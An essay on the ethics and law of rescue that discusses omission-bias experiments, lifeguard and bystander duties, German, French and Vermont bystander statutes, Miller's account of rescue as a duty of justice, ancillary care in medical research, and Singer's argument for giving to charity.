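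Judgments about deception are also an imperfect guide to judgments about rescue. If a friend sells you a car and mentions no faults, you will probably assume there are none, but you would infer much less from a stranger's silence. If the car does have faults, the friend has in effect given you false information, much as the gatekeeper Pittwood did by leaving his gate open. A lifeguard who stays in the chair usually misleads nobody, and the swimmer's danger does not depend on what anyone believes about the lifeguard. People might therefore judge a friend's silence to be almost as bad as lying without judging a lifeguard's inaction to be almost as bad as killing.

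### Parents and physicians

Many people show omission bias even when they imagine themselves as parents or doctors, so a responsible role does not remove the bias altogether. Baron describes a 1990 experiment with Ilana Ritov in which participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Most participants would vaccinate only if the vaccine's risk was well below 9 in 10,000, and the highest risk they would accept averaged about 5 in 10,000. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000, leaving the child in greater danger, even though parents have about as strong a duty to protect a child as anyone.

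Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to imagine being a physician whose patient has an infection with a 20 per cent chance of causing brain damage. A procedure would prevent this but has a 15 per cent chance of causing brain damage itself. In a matching case, the two risks were swapped. Averaged over both cases, participants rated doing nothing 11 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. The gap was 14 points when they imagined being the patient and 23 when they imagined being a public health official, but these differences between the roles could be due to chance. Most people still preferred the safer option in each case, so the bias was modest, but imagining being a doctor did not appear to remove it.

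However, neither experiment included anyone who neglects a duty. A physician who decides against a risky procedure is still looking after the patient, unlike Dr Lowns, who refused to go to a boy having a seizure. Experiments on euthanasia have a similar limitation. Cushman and Young (2011) write that people typically judge a lethal injection worse than deliberately withholding life-prolonging treatment from a terminally ill patient, the contrast that Rachels attacked. But many people think that a doctor may stop treating a dying patient, so they may not see the omission as a breach of duty. A better test would compare a doctor who poisons a diabetic patient with one who withholds the patient's insulin to kill him.

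### The manager and the technician

A person's role can also increase the blame they receive for the same conduct. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, told 209 people about a company that saves money by installing a cheap spare part. In one version, the part increases emissions, and neither the manager nor the technician cares about the environmental harm. The manager sometimes decides to install the part and sometimes leaves the decision to the technician.

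Participants blamed the manager more than the technician, regardless of which of them had made the decision. Causal involvement alone could not explain this, because when the technician decided, participants judged the two equally responsible for *causing* the harm. A general tendency to react more strongly to high-ranking people could not explain it either, because participants gave the technician more of the praise when the part reduced emissions.

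Willemsen and colleagues found that people expect more of those in charge, but their experiment did not test omissions. Someone might see the manager who left the decision to the technician as failing to supervise, but the experiment did not compare such a failure with an equivalent act. The results therefore do not show whether people judge a manager's omissions differently from a manager's acts, or by how much.

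They also report that participants in Haidt and Baron's experiments blamed a superior much more than an employee for the same harmful action. The role therefore made the act worse in those cases, whereas friendship mainly made the omission worse in the car sale. If a lifeguard's role made drowning someone and watching someone drown worse by the same amount, the gap between them would not change.

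### The gardener and the Queen

Suppose that a palace gardener doesn't water the roses during a hot fortnight, and they die. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them. Yet people say that the gardener's failure to water them caused the roses to die, and hardly anyone would say this of the Queen's. In *Marbles in Inaction*, Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg raise the same problem about football, asking why we would say that a goal went in because the defender didn't block the ball, rather than because the goalkeeper didn't.

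One answer is that an omission counts as a cause only when it departs from a norm. In the philosopher Sarah McGrath's version, a person's failure to act causes an event if the act would have been a normal way of preventing it. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what people are supposed to do. Watering the roses is the gardener's job and not the Queen's, so only the gardener's failure to water them causes their death.

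If the theory is right, a job could make an omission seem more like an act. Spranca and colleagues found that most students who thought John's silence less bad said this was because it played a smaller part in causing Ivan's illness. A lifeguard's duty might remove that reason for leniency by making the lifeguard's inaction a cause of the drowning.

Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, tested the theory in a series of experiments. In one, Janet is supposed to oil a machine, but neither she nor Kate does, and it breaks down. When the story made Kate the official backup, 92 per cent of participants agreed that her failure caused the breakdown, compared with 21 per cent when nobody expected her to oil the machine. Nearly everyone called Janet's failure a cause in both versions, so Kate's neglect of her backup role did not lead people to excuse Janet.

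To check whether participants had guessed what the experimenters wanted to hear, Henne and colleagues gave other people a longer version of the story, which said that Kate's failure "allowed" the machine to break down, and later asked them to fill in the missing verb from memory. Seventy-one per cent of those who had read that Kate was the backup wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 48 per cent of the others. In further experiments, people who did well on a test of careful thinking were as sensitive to Kate's duty as people who did badly.

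Other experiments give the theory less support. Henne, Bello and colleagues begin *Norms and the meaning of omissive enabling conditions* with Pittwood's conviction and the point that any passer-by also failed to shut his gate. They showed 796 people diagrams of a music machine and asked whether the wire not touching the battery "causes" or "allows" the music to play. The diagrams showed whether the wire was supposed to touch the battery, but this made little difference to the answers. It mattered more whether the diagrams included a case where the wire was disconnected but no music played. People who had seen such a case tended to say "allows". This result is weak evidence about gatekeepers, because a wire has no duties and nobody can blame it.

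In five experiments with 2,688 participants, *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* found that people regard someone who breaks a norm as more of a cause even when the norm is silly or unrelated to the outcome. If this applies to lifeguards, people might think that a lifeguard's inaction did more to cause a drowning because the lifeguard was wearing the wrong colour of shorts, which looks like a mistake. People may sometimes decide first that somebody misbehaved, and then exaggerate that person's part in what happened. And if they call the lifeguard's omission a cause only because the lifeguard had a duty to act, its being a cause can't explain why the omission is so wrong.

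The strictness of the rule being broken might also explain omission bias itself. Recommending the dressing to Ivan breaks a strict rule against making people ill, while saying nothing breaks at most a looser rule about warning them. In *Is there really an omission effect?*, Willemsen and Reuter (2016) argue that earlier experimenters did not make sure the act and the omission broke equivalent rules. When the rules were equivalent, the difference between judgments of acts and omissions disappeared, even if the person foresaw and intended the harm.

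This helps the lifeguard comparison only if a lifeguard's duty to rescue is as strict as the duty not to drown people. If one pool attendant breaks a rule by opening a chlorine valve, and another breaks an equally important rule by not closing it, it would be unsurprising if people judged them alike. A defender of the act-omission distinction can agree, and add that in most of life the moral duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them.

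### How to test the lifeguard

A more direct experiment would use four stories set on a calm day. A tourist or a lifeguard wants a swimmer dead, and either holds the swimmer's head under or watches the swimmer drown. Suppose participants give the tourist 90 out of 100 for drowning the swimmer and 50 for watching, and give the lifeguard 95 for drowning the swimmer. If the role makes the omission something like an act, the lifeguard should also score close to 95 for watching. A score of about 75 would suggest that the lifeguard breaks a separate duty. A score near 50 would suggest that the role only increases the danger a rescuer must accept, though a proper test of that idea would also need versions with a rough sea.

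A score of 95 for watching would still be hard to interpret, because ratings bunch together at the top of a scale. A participant who thinks one lifeguard dreadful and the other even worse can rate the second only slightly higher. It would help to ask participants for prison sentences as well as ratings, as DeScioli and colleagues did, or to ask which lifeguard behaved worse.

Blame ratings also cannot show what people think a lifeguard is *permitted* to do, so the experimenters should ask separately whether the lifeguard may drive over the sleeping sunbather to save five swimmers.

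### From opinions to duties

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what people believe, and Baron thinks beliefs about acts and omissions are a poor guide to morality. He argues that if we put our moral intuitions aside and cared only about getting other people what they value, we would advise people to treat acts and omissions alike when their consequences are the same. He accepts that it is often useful to make particular people responsible for particular decisions, since others who interfere may weaken the arrangement. But he sees no useful arrangement that would suffer if the car seller told a stranger about the fault.

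Baron's argument is serious, but it rests on the premise that only consequences matter, which defenders of the distinction reject. His experiments don't support that premise. He and his colleagues called the students' leniency a "bias" because they had already accepted philosophical arguments that the distinction is irrelevant. The 65 per cent who thought John's silence less bad don't refute those arguments either.

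Opinions also vary between countries. Baron and Joan Miller asked American and Indian students about someone who could donate bone marrow to save a life. The Indian students were more likely to say that the person had to donate, even to a stranger on the other side of the world. Learning that the patient was the donor's cousin affected the Americans more. The students' answers cannot establish which group, if either, is right about whether the stranger has a claim to the marrow.

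People's expectations can affect what a professional has agreed to do. Baron expects his own doctor to read his blood-test results before filing them, but not another doctor who happens to see them on a table. He explains this as a promise that is part of being someone's doctor. If a survey found that almost everyone, including lifeguards, expects lifeguards to swim out in a moderate sea to rescue someone, that would be good evidence that people who take the job agree to do so, but it would not show that breaking the agreement is as bad as drowning someone.

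## The passer-by: whether citizens have a role-based duty to rescue

A tourist who watches a swimmer drown has no job at the beach and has made no promise to anyone. In most common-law countries he can leave without breaking the law, but in Germany, France or Vermont a prosecutor could charge him. Some writers argue that his duty to rescue still comes from a role, that of citizen.

### Laws that require anyone to help

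Section 323c of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) makes it a crime to fail to help in an accident, common danger or emergency if help is necessary and "can reasonably be expected under the circumstances". People must help in particular when they can do so without substantial danger to themselves and without breaching other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison.

In October 2016 an 83-year-old man fell in a bank in Essen and lay unconscious beside the cash machines. Security cameras recorded four customers walking past him before a fifth called an ambulance, and he died a week later. Three of the four told a court that they had taken him for a homeless man asleep. The court fined them between €2,400 and €3,600. The fourth escaped punishment for medical reasons. According to Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*, a medical report found that he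 would have died even if they had helped. An English claim for negligence would have failed for that reason alone, but the German offence is failing to help, whether or not help would have worked.

French penalties are heavier. The government guide *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?*, from Service-Public, gives a maximum of five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, or seven years and €100,000 if the victim is under sixteen. To be guilty, the bystander must have known of a serious and imminent danger and deliberately withheld help that carried no risk to anyone. In one of the guide's examples, a passenger on the metro sees a man rubbing himself against a woman he doesn't know, and neither steps in nor tells the staff. Prosecutors could charge that passenger, but not a driver who sees a woman trapped in a car in a fast-rising river, calls the emergency services and stays on the bank.

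In *Soins en urgence à des personnes accidentées sur la voie publique* (2018), the French deputy Anne Brugnera asked the government whether people who give first aid in the street need more legal protection. The justice ministry thought not, replying that bystanders may have to both call for help and do what they can themselves, but that the law does not require them to succeed. A French bystander's guilt therefore doesn't depend on luck in the way that the damages against Dr Lowns did, although a victim seeking compensation has to prove that the bystander's indifference made the harm worse.

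In 1967 Vermont became the first American state to pass a law requiring bystanders to help people in grave danger. According to Guiora and Dyer's *Bystander Legislation* (2020), a person who knows that somebody is exposed to grave physical harm must "give reasonable assistance". The duty does not apply if helping would be dangerous, would interfere with important duties to others, or is unnecessary because others are already helping. The maximum fine is $100. A bill before the Vermont General Assembly, *An act relating to providing reasonable assistance to a person* (2009), would have raised it to $1,000, but FindLaw's *Emergency medical care* still listed it as $100 in 2024. Vermont also makes an exception for assisted dying. Under *No duty to aid*, a terminally ill patient who takes a lethal dose of medication does not count as exposed to grave physical harm, so relatives at the bedside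 need not try to save the patient.

Convictions under these laws are rare. In 2021 German courts tried 133 people for failing to help and convicted 67, about one in 10,000 of everyone they convicted that year. Guiora and Dyer contacted about 450 courthouses in the ten American states with bystander laws, some of which cover only particular crimes. Fewer than half replied, and about 60 per cent of those could not search their records. The remaining courthouses, fewer than 90, reported almost no charges. These figures might mean that most people help, but people who walk away from an emergency are also hard to trace, and the Essen customers happened to be on camera. French judges have sometimes been severe. *A Radical Community of Aid* (Yeager 1993) mentions a man who was sentenced to three years for walking away after his son-in-law fell through the ice into a deep canal.

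### Passers-by and guarantors

German law punishes some people far more heavily than others for doing nothing. Under section 13 of the *Criminal Code*, a person can commit an ordinary crime such as homicide by failing to prevent a result. This applies only if the person is legally responsible for preventing the result and the omission is equivalent to committing the crime by a positive act. German lawyers call people with this responsibility guarantors. Parents are guarantors for their children, and doctors for the patients they are treating.

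Suppose a hospital patient stops breathing. A visitor and the doctor treating her both see it and walk away, each content for her to die, although either could have saved her by pressing the alarm. The visitor faces at most a year in prison for failing to assist. A court could convict the doctor of homicide, for which the sentence can be life. If the patient had been beyond saving, like the man in the bank, the doctor could not be guilty of killing her, because nobody could have prevented her death.

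Section 13 gives some support to both sides of the argument about lifeguards. It makes a guarantor who lets someone die guilty of the same crime as a killer, which fits the conduct reading. But it also allows the court to reduce the penalty, which could support the separate-duty reading, since a reduction would make little sense if a guarantor's omission were always as bad as the matching act.

Judges in Washington State have also kept the two kinds of duty apart. Guiora and Dyer report that the state's supreme court rejected prosecutors' attempt to base a manslaughter charge on a failure to report a violent offence. French prosecutors, by contrast, have used the general offence against a professional. The Cour de cassation (2009), France's highest criminal court, dismissed the appeal of a GP who had received a six-month suspended sentence for failing to help while on call, under the same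 article that covers the passenger on the metro. Because the maximum sentence is five years, French judges can take account of a doctor's job by sentencing him more severely than a passer-by, without treating him as a killer.

If citizenship is a role that includes a duty to rescue, that duty is much less demanding than a doctor's. German law requires citizens to help one another in emergencies, but it does not make them guarantors of one another's survival. Anyone who bases the duty to rescue on citizenship has to explain this difference.

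### The argument from citizenship

The legal scholar Steven Heyman defended the citizenship view in *Foundations of the duty to rescue* (1994). According to the political philosopher David Miller's summary in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Heyman argues that people submit to a state so that it will protect their basic rights. Most of the time they do their part indirectly, by obeying the law and paying taxes, and leave protection to officials. But when a fire breaks out and only one passer-by has seen it, the fire brigade can do nothing until she rings. For those few minutes, the community has in effect conscripted her. On this view, her role is so light because she is only standing in for professionals until they arrive.

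Miller finds versions of this view in work by Alison McIntyre on whether duty-to-rescue statutes are legitimate, by Arthur Ripstein on the distinction between moral, civil and criminal duties to rescue, and by Laura Valentini on when needy fellow citizens have a right to assistance. The idea is older than this work. Yeager notes that Plato wanted to penalise bystanders who did not help an assault victim, and that Cicero thought a man who fails to oppose a wrong when he can is as guilty as one who deserts his country.

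An advantage of the argument is that it explains why a government might be able to demand rescue, rather than leave it to kindness. A man who expects his neighbours to ring the fire brigade when his house is burning, but won't ring for theirs, takes more from the arrangement than he gives. Guiora and Dyer describe a duty to dial 911, the American emergency number, as a restatement of the social contract. They helped promote a Utah bill that would have punished failure to call with up to six months in prison or a $1,000 fine, but legislators defeated it twice.

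One difficulty is that most citizens never chose to be citizens. Simmons, who thinks that roles bind only people who accept them, would say that being born in Bavaria does not bind anyone to a citizen's duties. Hardimon would reply that citizenship, like being a son or a sister, can bind people who never chose it, if on reflection they find the role acceptable.

Miller's objection would apply even if Hardimon is right. He thinks a traveller's duty to rescue a stranger is just as compelling abroad as at home, where the stranger is probably a fellow citizen. If a compatriot and a foreigner are both drowning and the traveller can save only one, Miller thinks he usually has more reason to save the compatriot, but whichever of them he did not save would have no grounds to complain of being wronged. Miller also considers how much risk a rescuer must accept. Suppose a walker must accept a one in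 10,000 risk of drowning to pull a compatriot out of a canal, but need not accept a risk of one in 100. If citizenship were the source of the duty, the limit should be lower for a foreigner, but Miller thinks it is the same.

A defender of the citizenship view could answer that visitors join the arrangement for as long as they stay, since the local police protect them and the local laws bind them. Section 323c applies to a Danish tourist in Hamburg as much as to a German. But suppose a lone sailor in mid-ocean finds a man of another nationality in the water beside a sinking yacht. It would be dreadful for the sailor to leave him there, even though they share no state and neither has been paying for the other's protection.

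Citizenship may still explain why a state may *punish* people who fail to rescue. Miller's objection doesn't apply to this narrower claim, because he leaves legal enforcement aside. A government that provides ambulances depends on people to call them, and it can reasonably require this of everyone who might need one. Citizenship would then determine how people perform a duty they already have as human beings, much as Moreau thinks a tax system determines how they help the poor. The prosecutor in the Essen case, Nina Rezai, seems to have had both ideas in mind. She said that the customers had broken a duty of solidarity towards *Mitmenschen*, their fellow human beings, and asked for a punishment that would show that Germany was not turning into a society that looks away.

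### Why being close might matter

For Miller, rescue is a duty of justice, which means the person in danger has a right to it and other people may enforce that right. In one of his examples, someone who can't swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea to make him save a struggling bather. The duty also doesn't depend on doing the most good. Miller imagines a man hurrying to catch the weekly plane to a famine relief operation that will stall without him. The man passes a drowning child, and Miller thinks he must save her even if he misses the plane and more people die as a result. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could say that the man should catch the plane, or that people do better in the long run by following a simple rule to save whoever is in front of them. Miller thinks neither answer captures how strict the man's duty to the child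 is.

Miller must then explain why the duty falls on someone who just happens to be there. Distance has no moral importance in itself, so he looks for the reason in things that usually come with being close.

The most persuasive reason is the victim's vulnerability. Usually only a person nearby will notice the danger and arrive in time, so the victim depends entirely on what that person decides. Miller concedes that this can also happen at a distance, as when the operator of the only drone nearby sees someone in danger through its camera. A more ordinary case is a radio amateur in Norwich who is the only person to pick up a distress call from a yacht off Iceland. He is far from the crew, but he must still ring the coastguard.

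Miller also appeals to the personal encounter between rescuer and victim. They often exchange a word or a look, and it would be appalling to turn away after that because helping was inconvenient. But the man in the bank was unconscious and could not exchange either. And if eye contact were important to the duty, people could weaken their obligations by avoiding it.

Miller's remaining suggestion concerns personal space. People claim a kind of authority over the area around their bodies, and object when a stranger stands too close, so perhaps they should also take responsibility for harm that happens there. But a drowning swimmer may be a hundred yards away, well outside anyone's personal space. Miller replies that the space can stretch, since a woman can demand that a stalker keep out of her sight even if he never comes near her. However, she could not demand this of a man eating a sandwich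 at the same distance. Her complaint seems to be about what the stalker is doing to her rather than where he is standing, so the example doesn't show that she has authority over the whole area.

The duty therefore seems to depend mostly on vulnerability, and closeness is mainly a sign of it. Another of Miller's reasons for keeping the link with closeness is that it stops the duty from taking over people's lives. Most people are rarely beside someone in mortal danger, but a duty to rescue anyone at any distance might leave them little freedom. This is one reason the pond case may be a poor guide to what people owe the distant poor.

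Once the duty has arisen, nobody can escape it by walking out of earshot, but Miller thinks people may avoid places where they are likely to have to rescue someone. Miller calls a person who goes out of their way to do this "something of a moral louse", but thinks they wrong nobody.

### Several people on the same beach

When a swimmer gets into trouble off a crowded beach, her life doesn't depend on any one person there. Miller argues that the duty to rescue her belongs at first to the whole group, who must share it out fairly before anyone has a duty of justice to do a particular thing. People often do this without speaking, as when two of them sit down to row a boat and a third launches it. If only one person needs to swim, they might draw straws. An unfair choice doesn't bind the person chosen, so if the others pick Darren because they dislike people of his type, justice doesn't require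 him to go.

The difficult cases are those where people refuse to do their share. Suppose that Alice tries to organise the others and offers to swim if they choose her, but they ignore her. Miller thinks she has a strong moral reason to save the swimmer, but not a duty of justice. He compares her case to that of two men, Ben and Charles, who borrow Mary's car and accidentally damage it. Each owes her half the cost of the repair. If Ben won't pay, Charles does not then owe Ben's half as well.

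Miller applies the same reasoning to five drowning swimmers and five people on the shore, each of whom ought to save one swimmer. Four of the people on the shore turn away. The fifth owes one rescue as a matter of justice. After that, he may have a humanitarian duty to go back for the others if that would not demand too much of him. He would be at fault for refusing, but nobody would be entitled to force him, and the swimmers he left would have a complaint only against the four who did nothing.

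In Miller's clearest example, somebody on a beach sees a bather thrashing about and tells the lifeguard, who replies that he will see to it when he has finished his lunch. The other person jumps in and saves the bather. Miller points out that this rescuer had the right to force the lifeguard to go, and can demand compensation from him for any costs, whereas the lifeguard has no such rights against the rescuer. This gives a good account of what the lifeguard's job adds, because although both of them ought to make sure that the bather survives, the rescue was the lifeguard's work and he left it to somebody else.

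The account is less convincing if the second person stays on the beach too. If the lifeguard had fainted and nobody else had been there, the bather would have had a right to the second person's help. It is strange for her to lose this right because the lifeguard is lazy rather than ill. Miller answers that principles of justice set out what people should do on the assumption that others will follow them too, so it would be odd if the presence of other people with the same duty made no difference. That explains why the second person may wait a moment for the lifeguard to get up, and why he can complain afterwards, but it doesn't show that the bather has no claim on him once the lifeguard has plainly refused.

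The law of debt offers an alternative. Borrowers sometimes agree that the lender can demand the whole sum from any one of them, who can then recover the others' shares. Miller mentions groups of this kind but says that strangers at the water's edge have made no such agreement. That is true, but the arrangement exists to protect the lender from borrowers who default, and a drowning woman needs protection far more than a lender does. If bystanders owed rescue on these terms, each would have to save her when the others refused, provided it was still easy, and could then claim against them. Under this arrangement, Miller's rescuer would keep all his rights against the lifeguard.

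Miller is unsure whether, if the lifeguard won't move, a person who can't swim may force the other bystander to attempt the rescue. He says that humanitarian duties are generally unenforceable, but that there might be exceptions when helping requires very little and would do a great deal of good. Easy rescues meet both conditions. If force is permissible in such cases, the humanitarian duty differs little in practice from a duty of justice.

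Vermont's statute excuses a bystander if others are already helping, but not merely because others should be. The court in Essen likewise fined three customers who had all ignored the same man.

### Paying someone else to do the rescuing

Miller's argument about freedom works only if emergencies are rare. A strong swimmer who lives beside a dangerous beach might be near a drowning person every week. Miller writes in a note that where people are likely to need rescuing, the duty should go to paid professionals such as lifeguards and helicopter crews.

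This suggests that professional duties to rescue derive from a duty that everyone shares, as in Goodin's account of assignment. Suppose a lifeguard costs a town £30,000 for the summer and 3,000 adults live there. Each of them can meet part of the shared duty by paying £10 in tax, and the strong swimmer no longer has to spend her weekends watching the water. The lifeguard must also save a foreign visitor who has paid the town nothing, because the residents already owed easy rescue to anyone in the water and hired the lifeguard to carry out that duty. So although citizens organise and pay for the service, the duty it fulfils isn't limited to citizens.

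The danger a lifeguard must accept is harder to derive in this way. If each of the 3,000 residents would have had to run a one in a million risk of death over the summer, the risks add up to three in 1,000, and the lifeguard might take on that total in return for a wage. This could justify many slightly dangerous rescues, but not a single swim through storm surf with a one in 50 chance of drowning, because no resident had a duty to take such a risk and so the town had none to hand over. If the lifeguard has a duty to make that swim, it is because he agreed to do more than the residents owed.

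Even with a lifeguard on the beach, the residents still have to deal with the rescues he misses.

### Whether passers-by must prepare

Towns cannot station a professional everywhere that someone might have a cardiac arrest. Brugnera told the French government that people whose lives are in danger in a public place have only about a 4 per cent chance of survival, and that more volunteers nearby might improve it. Someone who has never learned first aid can call an ambulance but may be able to do little else. French law does not penalise her for lacking these skills, since it requires no more than she can do.

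Miller thinks that people may have a responsibility to learn basic skills such as first aid, and refers to Chiara Cordelli's *Prospective Duties and the Demands of Beneficence* for a longer argument. He also suggests that people may owe it to others not to make themselves permanently incapable of rescuing anyone. These suggestions fit poorly with his own theory, because if the duty of rescue begins when two people meet, it is unclear whom a woman fails by skipping a first-aid course ten years before the meeting.

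One possible answer is that she fails whoever eventually collapses in front of her. A man who digs a hole in a footpath and leaves it uncovered wrongs the walker who falls in the next morning, even though he did not know who it would be. People can therefore owe care to someone they cannot yet identify. But unlike her, the man created a danger, so a defender of the act-omission distinction may say that her duty is weaker than his.

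A duty to learn first aid must stop short of a duty to study medicine, and the time that training takes is a plausible basis for the limit. Suppose that a first-aid course takes six hours and that one person in 500 who takes it goes on to save a stranger's life. That is 3,000 hours of training for each life saved, much less than the time a survivor can expect to live. Now suppose that a medical degree takes 10,000 hours and raises the chance of saving a stranger in the street to one in 100. Some people should become doctors for other reasons, but training passers-by to that level would take a million hours for each life saved, or more than a century, which is longer than a survivor can expect to live.

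Citizenship may explain a duty to prepare for rescue better than it explains the duty to rescue itself. A government could teach everyone first aid at school, or require a first-aid course for a driving licence, so that people couldn't avoid difficult rescues by never learning how to help. People would then be preparing as members of a society that had divided the work fairly, although the person they eventually helped might be a tourist.

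Even so, a citizen would have a much looser duty to prepare than a GP, who must keep his emergency bag stocked. A teacher who has forgotten her first-aid course can be forgiven, and nobody expects her to carry bandages on a walk.

Tina Rulli and David Wendler argue in *The Duty to Take Rescue Precautions* that people should take reasonable steps to avoid needing rescue. A hill walker who sets out in sandals, without a map or a torch, treats the mountain rescue volunteers unfairly. They have a reason to be angry with him, and perhaps to charge him for the rescue, but if he breaks his ankle and they can reach him safely, it is hard to believe that they would be permitted to leave him on the mountain.

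## The wealthy donor: whether means to help can create a similar duty

A team studying malaria in Mali discovers that one of its volunteers has a severe congenital heart defect, unrelated to malaria. No hospital in Mali can treat it, but surgeons in the researchers' country could operate if somebody flew her there. Without surgery, she is at high risk of dying.

Rulli and Millum ask whether the researchers have to pay for the woman's flight and operation. The researchers are not her doctors, and the cost would be far greater than that of the clothes a walker muddies in a rescue. But they have access to much more money than most people she is likely to meet. If having the money is enough to give them a duty to help, a dentist in Lyon who has just as much money and has never been to Mali would seem to have the same duty.

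### What a research volunteer entrusts

Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky think researchers' duties have a narrower source. According to *The clinical investigator-subject relationship*, they think researchers owe volunteers more than the study's protocol requires but less than a personal doctor would. In their view, a volunteer entrusts only part of her health to the researchers. *A Just Standard* gives examples of what she permits, such as collecting confidential information about her, taking samples from her body and carrying out procedures on it. These permissions make her vulnerable, and in return the researchers must help with needs that the study reveals. Ethicists call this help ancillary care.

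*Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa* explains that Richardson and Belsky separate the scope of the duty from its strength. Scope depends on the research question, the procedures and what the volunteer consented to. Toothache, for example, would fall outside the scope of a trial of malaria prevention. Whether the heart defect falls inside it could depend on how the researchers found it. If they listened to her heart because the drug they were testing might disturb its rhythm, she entrusted her heart to them in a way she did not entrust her teeth. If a nurse merely noticed her blue lips in the waiting room, perhaps only the general duty to rescue applies.

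The strength of the duty depends on how badly off the volunteer would be without care, whether she could get it elsewhere, how deep her relationship with the researchers is, how much gratitude they owe her, and what the care would cost. In Mali, her need and lack of alternatives weigh heavily in favour of helping, and the cost weighs heavily against it. The list includes no rule for weighing them against each other. Rulli and Millum think that a researcher who isn't rich doesn't have to pay, and that a team with a small budget may not have to either, especially if other patients would lose out. They add that the researchers can still press for better heart care in Mali, which might save a later patient but will probably come too late for this volunteer.

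In 2021 CIOMS, an international council of medical organisations, issued the first guidance that clearly treated ancillary care as something researchers owe, according to *A chronological discourse analysis of ancillary care provision in guidance documents*. *Ancillary Care* found that in a trial at a clinic on the Myanmar border, the investigators and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, largely met their obligations to provide this care, while Oxford University, the trial's official sponsor, seemed to have no significant role in the clinic's health services.

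Partial entrustment explains why the volunteer has a claim that an equally sick neighbour lacks, but a duty based on means does not distinguish between them. Rulli and Millum point out that researchers who never meet a sick child could send money to treat one elsewhere, and so could "everyone with extra means".

People often try to avoid this conclusion by limiting the duty to victims they can identify. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old in Oregon with leukaemia, died after the state's health programme refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant, and the televised case caused an outcry. Rulli and Millum doubt that whether a victim can be identified matters morally. A visitor to Calcutta can identify and touch the children begging there, yet most people regard helping them as charity, not a duty. Rulli and Millum think people are moved by how vividly they notice a need, which is a fact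 about human psychology.

### Whether a helper has to look

A research team could avoid such dilemmas by deliberately avoiding discoveries that would raise them. Whether this is permissible also matters for donors, because most rich people never encounter the people their money could save.

Geneticists regularly face this question. When they sequence the genes of someone with kidney disease, the same data could reveal a risk of cancer or heart failure. Many ethicists think that researchers must report serious, treatable risks they find by chance but need not search for them. In *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020) argue that the duty of easy rescue can require researchers to search for such risks as well as report them. On their version of the duty, people must help when the burden on them is reasonably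 bearable and the expected benefit is large by comparison.

They compare two walkers. One sees somebody being swept down a fast river and has a 50 per cent chance of reaching them with a life preserver. The other hears a cry from a slow river where pranksters often shout for help, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody is in the water. If so, the walker could certainly save them. It seems clear that the first walker must throw the life preserver and the second must go and look.

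An American list names 56 genes in which doctors can do something useful about dangerous variants. By one estimate, a person has a 1.7 per cent chance of carrying such a variant. Koplin and colleagues think researchers would have to search for these variants if doing so were as easy as pushing a button, but they concede that it is not that easy yet. They also accept that the duty would in principle cover a stranger who brought a file of genetic data to the laboratory, although they think researchers have additional reasons to put their own volunteers first.

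Jeremy Garrett, in *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics*, objects to treating these findings as rescue cases. Philosophers describe a rescue as a random, unforeseen encounter between two people, but undetected genetic disease is predictable. Koplin and colleagues report that he would prefer targeted or population-wide screening, so that research institutions can spend their money on research. Koplin and colleagues agree that public screening might reach more people, and more fairly. But they argue that researchers are not excused while no such programme exists, just as a passer-by is not excused when a lifeguard refuses to go in. The analogy is persuasive when one child is drowning, but a laboratory would be doing something closer to setting up a permanent lifeguard service, and it is less clear that the passer-by must do that.

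In *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies*, the physician Nix (2026) criticises a similar argument that Koplin and colleagues made about brain scans. Nix cites a test with 1,000 scans, of which 21 showed a potentially serious lesion. Radiographers, who are trained to take scans but not to diagnose from them, flagged 66 and were right about only five. Radiologists caught all 21 but also raised 158 false alarms, so fewer than one in eight of the people they flagged had such a lesion. Even a correct finding may do little good. In another study, 93 of 98 people with a certain kind of symptomless brain cyst needed no surgery during ten years of follow-up.

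Nix concludes that the duty of easy rescue doesn't apply, because it requires virtual certainty that the help will work and will hardly burden the recipient. This is too strict, since the walker must throw the life preserver even if it has a 50 per cent chance of working. But throwing it, unlike looking for medical problems, doesn't frighten seven other people into having tests. Anyone who argues for a duty to look has to subtract from the benefits the harm that looking does to people who never needed help. Donors should do the same when they choose a charity.

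### From the pond to the bank transfer

Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that comfortable people must give far more than they do. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* describes the essay, which Singer wrote in 1971, as an inspiration for the modern effective giving movement. The argument has four steps:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
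2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", they ought to do it.
3. By giving to a good charity, comfortable people can prevent some of this suffering and death, and much of what they would otherwise buy is not of comparable importance.
4. They therefore ought to give.

The child in the pond supports the second step. Singer held that it makes no difference whether the child is ten yards or thousands of miles away, or whether millions of others could help equally well. No step relies on a job, a promise or a relationship, so the duty is general. The argument also does not require rejecting the act-omission distinction. Someone who agrees with Foot that sending poisoned food is much worse than sending none can accept all four steps.

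Taken literally, the second step requires people to keep giving until another gift would harm them about as much as it helped somebody else. Singer also offered a weaker principle, which *Study Guide Peter Singer's Famine Affluence and Morality* uses in its summary. It requires people to give up only what is not morally significant, such as many consumer purchases, but even this would change how most comfortable people live.

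The size of the duty depends partly on what it costs to save a life. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the American charity evaluator's largest grant to date, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. It also sees a one in four chance that the grant will do only about a third as much good as its best guess, or less, which would raise the cost to around $12,000 or more per life. Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* gives an average of about $5,000 per life for money that went to two malaria charities in 2022–2024.

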